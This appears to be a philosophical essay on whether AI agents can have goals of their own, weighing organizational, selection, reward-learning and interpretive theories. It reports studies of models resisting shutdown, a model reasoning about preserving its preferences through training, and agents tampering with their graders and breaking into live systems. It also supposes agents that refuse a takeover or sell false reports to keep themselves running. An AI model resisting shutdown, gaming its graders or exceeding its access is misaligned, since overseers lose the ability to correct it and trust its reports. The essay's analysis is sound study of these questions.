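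Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, argues that agents resist shutdown because they are pursuing goals and have tools and some awareness of their situation, not because they have a survival instinct. This explanation fits the poison experiment, in which the agents had a task they couldn't complete if they died. It fits the fight over energy less well, because nobody had given those agents a goal that surviving would help them reach. Learned habits of reasoning could explain both results, but companies train their models on broadly similar text, so the differences between models suggest that later training matters too. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different in current ones.

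### What behaviour can show about a norm

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, covers two well-known studies of self-preservation. In one, Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 major models in crises that threatened them with shutdown. Some models acted to prevent it, but they sometimes justified this by their value to the organization rather than any interest of their own. The scenarios also made a harmful act the only way to preserve the model's goal, so a model could have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve. In the other, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found a model reasoning explicitly about how to preserve its preferences through training. The review concludes that the evidence is not yet enough to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.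 Neither study tested whether models gather resources over a long period, the behaviour that matters most for an agent that pays for its own compute.

Better experiments could rule out some explanations. The choice over the last dollar is a cleaner test than the poison because stopping would complete the task. If an agent kept the dollar and left the report unfinished, it would not be keeping itself running to finish the report. It could still be pursuing another goal from training, or imitating stories in which characters try to stay alive. Ruling out those explanations would take many more trials, with different wordings and models whose training data the researchers knew.

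Even then, no pattern of choices could show that the norm came from the agent's own organization. An oak makes no choices, yet drought is bad for it because without water it stops renewing the tissues it is made of. On the organizational account, evidence for a norm comes from finding out which parts of a system its activity maintains and what happens to them when that activity stops.

Behaviour matters more once a system has a norm, because the test for agency also covers whether the system adjusts its behaviour to its own conditions of existence. OpenLife's agents had mixed results, adapting to shrinking budgets but never earning enough to cover their costs. Models are better at solving problems that people give them than at finding their own, so Masumori and colleagues propose adding a layer of software that turns the aim of persisting into concrete tasks and passes them to the model as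 if a user had assigned them.

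## Which goals an organizational account would assign

None of the agents described so far passes all four tests, but a designer might build one that does. The organizational account already has a rule for identifying such an agent's goals, and the rule makes no reference to prompts, rewards or owners.

Mossio and colleagues identify the goals of a self-maintaining system with the states in which it can continue to exist. The conditions it needs to exist are also the norms for judging whether its activity goes well or badly. These states usually form a range. For example, a person's temperature can vary by a degree or so without harm, so the body's goal is to stay within that range, not to reach a particular temperature.

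Bich narrows the rule by counting only the conditions that the system can influence. A plant needs the sun to keep shining but can't affect the sun, so its goals include turning its leaves toward the light but not keeping the sun shining. Bich also distinguishes a goal from an end point. A marble dropped into a bowl always comes to rest at the bottom, but resting there does nothing to keep the marble in existence, so the bottom is not its goal.

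### An agent that passed

Suppose an agent owns a small factory. Its robots replace its chips and disks as they wear out, its weights fade unless it retrains them, and it pays for power and raw materials by selling research reports. It also adjusts this work to its circumstances, for instance by making more chips when its existing ones start to fail faster.

Its goal would be to keep this arrangement going, and selling reports would be a function that serves that goal, as digestion does in an animal. The reports bring in money for the factory (C1), the factory maintains the machinery that writes them (C2), and writing reports does a different job from repairing chips (C3).

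On an organizational account, a false report that sold would perform its function as well as a true one, and a report that nobody paid for would only use up power, however good it was. Displeasing a client would be bad for the agent only if it lost money it needed, so losing one client out of fifty would be a minor setback, like missing a meal. It would be a real failure if the factory could no longer rebuild itself.

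Clients would be useful to this agent but would have no function in it, just as oxygen is useful to an animal but has no function in it. The agent would not need to produce reports in particular, since it could switch to translation if that paid better.

The people who built the agent could still have a purpose for it, as a shepherd has for a collie. But the agent could fail at that purpose without anything going badly for the agent itself.

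The rule determines what is good for a system, which may differ from what the system tries to do. A moth that flies into a candle acts against its own norms but still has them. The factory agent might spend its last dollar on finishing a report because its training had made it conscientious. But it could not always behave this way, because an agent that never acted for its own upkeep would fail the agency test.

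Upkeep is also a more limited goal than many that people worry about. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer can always do better by making more paperclips, but a factory that only aims to maintain itself gains nothing from more power, parts or savings than it can use. It is hard to say how much it can use, since a larger reserve protects against rarer disasters.

### Where the rule gives no single answer

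Applying the rule requires knowing which system must go on existing. Mossio and colleagues group self-maintaining systems into classes, such as humans or cats, by a minimal set of processes that every member must have. A member can change its way of life and remain in the class, as a person who goes blind remains human. They accept that what counts as the basic way of life depends on the context in which the class is defined, but hold that the answer is not arbitrary once that context is clear.

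Assigning goals by class works for humans because billions of them share the same organs and a common descent. The first agent with its own factory would have no such relatives. If it belonged to the class of report-writing agents, continuing to write reports would be part of its goal, and switching to translation would end it. If it belonged to the class of agents that support themselves by trade, the switch would be a change of job. Nothing about its factory determines which class is right.

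*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that whether a system is an agent at all depends on the frame of reference, including how an observer measures each condition of agency. An organizational theorist can reply that the factory's robots repair its chips regardless of who observes them. This is a good answer to doubts about whether the factory maintains itself, but it does not help us choose the class.

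#### Rewriting the self

An agent may also rewrite whatever makes it the agent it is. OpenLife's agents, for example, edit the files that describe who they are. If those files determine an agent's identity, a large enough edit replaces it with a different agent. If its identity lies elsewhere, the agent survives the edit as it would a change of opinion.

A caterpillar breaks down much of its body before it becomes a butterfly, but biologists count the two as one animal because its living organization never stops. By that standard, the factory agent would survive any edit to its files that left the factory running. But on the view that a network of habits can be an individual, such an edit could destroy the individual while every robot kept working.

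The rule is also too permissive about some edits. Suppose the factory agent ran short of money and rewrote itself as a tiny program that needed only one chip and a dollar's worth of power a year. The program would be much less likely to stop existing than the original agent, but whether the agent had preserved or destroyed itself would depend on how much of its old organization has to survive, which the rule doesn't specify.

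*Artificial Id* (2026) deals with a similar problem in the design of long-running agents. It treats alignment as a property of the whole persisting system, including its memory and the limits of its authority, not just of the model inside it. Records of identity and origin preserve continuity while the system changes, and hard constraints stay outside the part that adapts. An engineer could use such records to settle which system is the same agent. But the engineer would then decide what the agent must preserve, so the goal would no longer come from the agent's organization alone.

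#### Living partly on an allowance

Subsidies raise a different problem. Sami's $15 arrived each morning whatever sami had done the day before. Under Bich's version of the rule, keeping that money coming would not be one of sami's goals, even if sami passed the other tests, because sami had no influence over it. If the allowance fell to $10 and sami's costs stayed at $15, earning the other $5 would become one of its goals, because sami could affect that.

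If flattering the researchers raised the allowance, the result would change again, and keeping them flattered would count as part of the agent's upkeep. Babies also get what they need by crying, and they are clearly self-maintaining. But a baby's own cells rebuild its body from the milk, whereas money pays for nearly everything that keeps sami running.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) uses the term "partial precariousness" for cases where a need or a risk of elimination affects how a system behaves but does not constrain whether the same individual continues. Sami, which saved money as its balance fell and then received more the next morning, seems to fit. But closure is all or nothing, so the organizational account has no obvious way to assign a partly precarious agent part of a goal.

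### An agent that runs a shop

A more ordinary case helps compare rival theories of goals. An owner tells an agent to grow an online tea shop, and the agent pays for its own hosting from the shop's revenue. After paying suppliers, the shop has $50 a day left. The agent spends $20 of this on hosting and model calls and the other $30 on stock and advertising.

As long as trade is good, growing the shop and staying online require the same behaviour. The two goals conflict if a large retailer offers to take over the shop and run it with its own software, because sales would triple but the agent would stop for good. They also conflict if tea sales collapse. The agent could then spend its last money on an advertising campaign that would probably fail, or close the shop and earn $20 a day by translating.

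#### The prompt and the organization

On the simplest theory, an agent's goal is whatever its prompt states. Here the goal is to grow the shop, so the agent should accept the takeover and try the campaign. Owners normally think this way, and it is usually good enough. But "grow" could refer to sales, profit or the number of teas on offer, and a prompt does not show whether the agent has adopted the goal. For example, most of the models that Bottleneck Labs told to make money slept for most of the run.

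On the organizational account, the shop agent has no goals of its own, because the shop's income only pays for using a model and a server that other people maintain. Like any tool, the agent has what Bich calls extrinsic purposiveness, meaning that its purpose is distinct from its conditions of existence. The goal of growing the shop belongs to the owner. If the agent did pass the tests, the takeover would be bad for it and translating would be good for it, whatever the owner had asked for.

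#### Selection and learning

The philosopher Ruth Millikan is a leading defender of the view that natural selection gives parts their functions. Her theory also covers new cases. The function of a chameleon's skin is to match whatever is underneath it, so when the animal sits on a leaf that no ancestor sat on, its skin is supposed to match that leaf. If developers kept the versions of a model that followed instructions well, the shop agent's function is to follow its instructions. Growing this shop is then its function, even though no earlier version sold tea, so the takeover would be a success.

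Under Millikan's theory, the verdict would change if the agents had a history of selection. If a hosting company ran a thousand shop agents and repeatedly deleted those that fell behind on their bills and copied the rest, then after many rounds the surviving agents would have the traits that had kept earlier agents paid up. The function of those traits would be to pay the bill. This would come close to the organizational verdict without requiring any agent to maintain its own parts.

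In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) applies the historical approach to machine learning. In supervised learning, a program receives the right answer for each input, and its outputs don't affect what it sees next. In reinforcement learning, a program receives only a reward, and each action affects the situation it faces next. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can produce agents because it teaches a system to act for the sake of the consequences.

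One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action it computes an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the shop agent had learned this way, with profit as its reward. It valued advertising at 5, spent $10 on an advertisement, and reached a state whose best action it valued at 40. With γ at 0.9, the error is −10 + 36 − 5 = 21, so the estimate for advertising goes up. The agent learns to advertise even though advertising loses money that day.

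A real shop agent runs on a language model, and Butlin doesn't count a model as an agent if it has only learned to predict the next word. It could become one if people or programs rewarded it during training for completing long tasks, and it would remain one after the developer froze its weights. Its goals would then come from whatever its training rewarded, such as getting high marks for finished tasks. It would favour the takeover if that resembled outcomes that had earned good marks. Hosting bills would affect its goals only if they had affected the reward during training.

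Butlin accepts that if engineers trained a second model to copy the first one's decisions by supervised learning, the copy might run the shop identically and still not be an agent. Butlin reaches the same conclusion about "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp and so has no history of learning. On the organizational account, swampman would have goals as soon as it formed, because its heart would already be keeping it alive.

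#### Interpretation

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal to the extent that people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has the goal and acts sensibly to achieve it. He calls this method the intentional stance. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he denies that any system has goals in a stricter sense, and holds that systems only approximate the ideal of acting sensibly towards a goal, some better than others. To find the shop agent's goal, an observer would watch how it responded to takeover offers and slumps in sales. If it sold the shop to a retailer, but closed it and took up translation when sales fell, the observer could not predict its behaviour well by assuming that its goal was either growth or survival, and there would be no further fact about which goal it had.

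An organizational account does not treat the owner's role as special. Dennett's *Postscript, 1994* (1994) defends the idea that people are "survival machines" for their genes, produced by a design process that serves the genes' interests. In the original essay, Dennett imagined someone who wants to sleep for centuries and builds a robot to protect the sleeping body. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger with nobody awake to direct it. All its goals seem to come from the sleeper, but if human goals come from genes in much the same way, serving somebody else's interests does not distinguish the robot from a person. Organizational theorists can accept this because their test is whether a system maintains itself, and a robot that could not rebuild its own parts would fail it.

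| Theory | What fixes the goal | The shop agent's goal | Accept the takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The owner's words | Growing the shop | Yes |
| Organizational, as the agent is | The parts its activity maintains | None of its own | Yes, for the owner's sake |
| Organizational, if it passed the tests | The parts its activity maintains | Its own upkeep | No |
| Selection | The effects that led people to keep earlier versions | Following instructions, and so growing the shop | Yes |
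| Learning from reward | The reward in training | Whatever earned reward over whole tasks | If similar outcomes earned reward |
| Interpretation | The goal that best predicts its behaviour | Known only from its choices | Depends on what the agent is like |

The post *a phylogeny of agents* describes a similar conflict in an imagined firm with no human staff. The firm can be both aligned and misaligned, depending on which kind of agent an observer takes it to be. Likewise, an agent that refused the takeover would be disobedient if judged by the prompt but healthy if judged by its upkeep.

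An owner who wants to know what the agent will do next week should study its training and past choices, because neither the prompt nor the organizational account is much help with that. The organizational account is better suited to judging whether the takeover would be bad for the agent itself, as well as for anyone who wanted it to continue. It implies that the takeover would not be bad for any shop agent that people can build at present.

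### Whether upkeep would make agents dangerous

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) argues that machines that survived by maintaining themselves could be dangerous even if they were far less intelligent than humans. Agency evolved long before intelligence. Bacteria have no minds but kill more people than smart bombs do, and invasive species such as zebra mussels cause widespread harm without planning it. Hossaini describes a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and suggests that a machine like it could spread as these organisms do if it could produce its own replacements. Hossaini therefore wants engineering standards to restrict machines that take energy directly from their surroundings, energy audits to look for any that already do, and containment methods borrowed from epidemiology.

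The "if" condition is the weak point. The robot could not make its replacements, and the AI agents in this field buy their electricity through a hosting company. A ban on gathering energy directly would not affect these agents, and an energy audit would not distinguish them from other paying customers.

The biological examples are also dangerous more because they multiply than because they maintain themselves. One bacterium needs very little sugar, but a colony will use up all the sugar in its dish. Computer worms spread and do damage without maintaining anything. Agents can also do harm in pursuit of a score. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the live systems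 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, a reply in the same journal issue as Hossaini's article, argues that there is no threat of AI, as people now conceive it, becoming a responsible agent, because only living things can be one. Organisms use randomness to produce new, goal-directed behaviour, as the immune system does when it mutates its antibodies. Even if that is right, it doesn't answer Hossaini, because the bacteria and mussels in Hossaini's article aren't responsible agents either.

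#### Safety through dependence

Masumori and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenLife. They suggest treating alignment as "compatibility among persistence conditions" instead of obedience. Their agents need budgets, platforms, human oversight and the recognition of other agents to keep running, so an agent that harmed any of these would put its own future at risk. The researchers saw no agent try to seize resources or escape containment, but they note that people controlled the budgets and could stop any agent, so the result does not guarantee safety.

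Depending on other people can also put an agent at risk, because one that needs money or access has a reason to cooperate with anyone who offers them, even someone who may not mean well. One OpenLife agent, liv, accepted a key to an online service from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. No serious harm resulted, and the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact.

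The idea that dependence would make machines kind goes back at least to Samuel Butler in 1863. An obvious objection is that a tapeworm depends completely on its host but is not good for it. Lo and Zhao make this objection precise with a model of competing AI lineages, in which some instances are aligned and use resources to help people, while others use everything to copy themselves. If the help benefits people in general, who then support every lineage, the helpful lineages have fewer resources left for copying than their rivals, so natural selection works against helping.

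Helping can still pay when it works as insurance. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all, and people may choose to restore the ones that helped. Suppose that in a normal year a selfish instance becomes two and an aligned instance becomes 1.5 on average. One year in five, a fault stops everything, and people restore every aligned instance and no others. If a share f of the lineage is aligned, its long-run growth factor per year is

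(2 − 0.5f)^0.8 × f^0.2

This is highest when f is 0.8, at about 1.39. A wholly selfish lineage grows faster until the first fault, which wipes it out.

The benefit disappears if people restore all instances alike, because the selfish ones then get the insurance without being aligned. It also disappears if selfish instances can recover on their own. In this example, once half of them can, the best share of aligned instances is zero. Lo and Zhao find thresholds for both conditions in their model. They add that judging which systems deserve help takes effort but benefits everyone, so people will be tempted to leave it to others.

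OpenLife's agents depended on the researchers but apparently weren't selected for good conduct, since the researchers repaired failures and paid an allowance however the agents behaved. The researchers could have stopped an agent that misbehaved, which is a kind of selection. Lo and Zhao's model also partly supports Masumori and colleagues. In the model, AI systems that cannot restore themselves become more vulnerable as the human population shrinks, and this keeps them from driving people to extinction even if they are not aligned.

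Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how long such dependence can protect people. Mohseni infers an AI's preferences from its behaviour, as Dennett would, so the argument doesn't require an agent to pass the organizational tests. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to live as well as before. An AI that doesn't care about people could leave them that quarter and use the rest at full productivity, or it could take everything and do without human labour, at a fraction θ of full productivity. Some division leaves both sides better off than they would be apart only while θ is below 0.75, provided that a quarter of the resources is also enough to sustain the human work the AI relies on. The AI's capability matters only through its effect on θ. If θ is higher, people need either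 a way to seriously damage the AI's interests or an AI that cares about them.

Mohseni assumes that AI systems always gain from more resources, but an agent whose only goal is its own upkeep may not. A factory agent with enough power and parts might leave the rest to people. However, Mohseni also shows that if AI variants spread faster when they keep more resources, alignment lasts only while something reliably penalizes the misaligned ones. Agents that take only what they need would face the same competition, as would such bacteria in a crowded dish.

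Some unequal partnerships last. Mitochondria have lived inside other cells for more than a billion years, but Mohseni notes that the cell controls them, because its nucleus now holds most of their genes. In the AI equivalent, people would keep control of something agents need, such as power or chips. Hossaini's proposed limit on machines that gather their own energy would help them do so, and it might therefore appeal to Masumori and colleagues too, though they do not share Hossaini's fear of self-maintaining agents.
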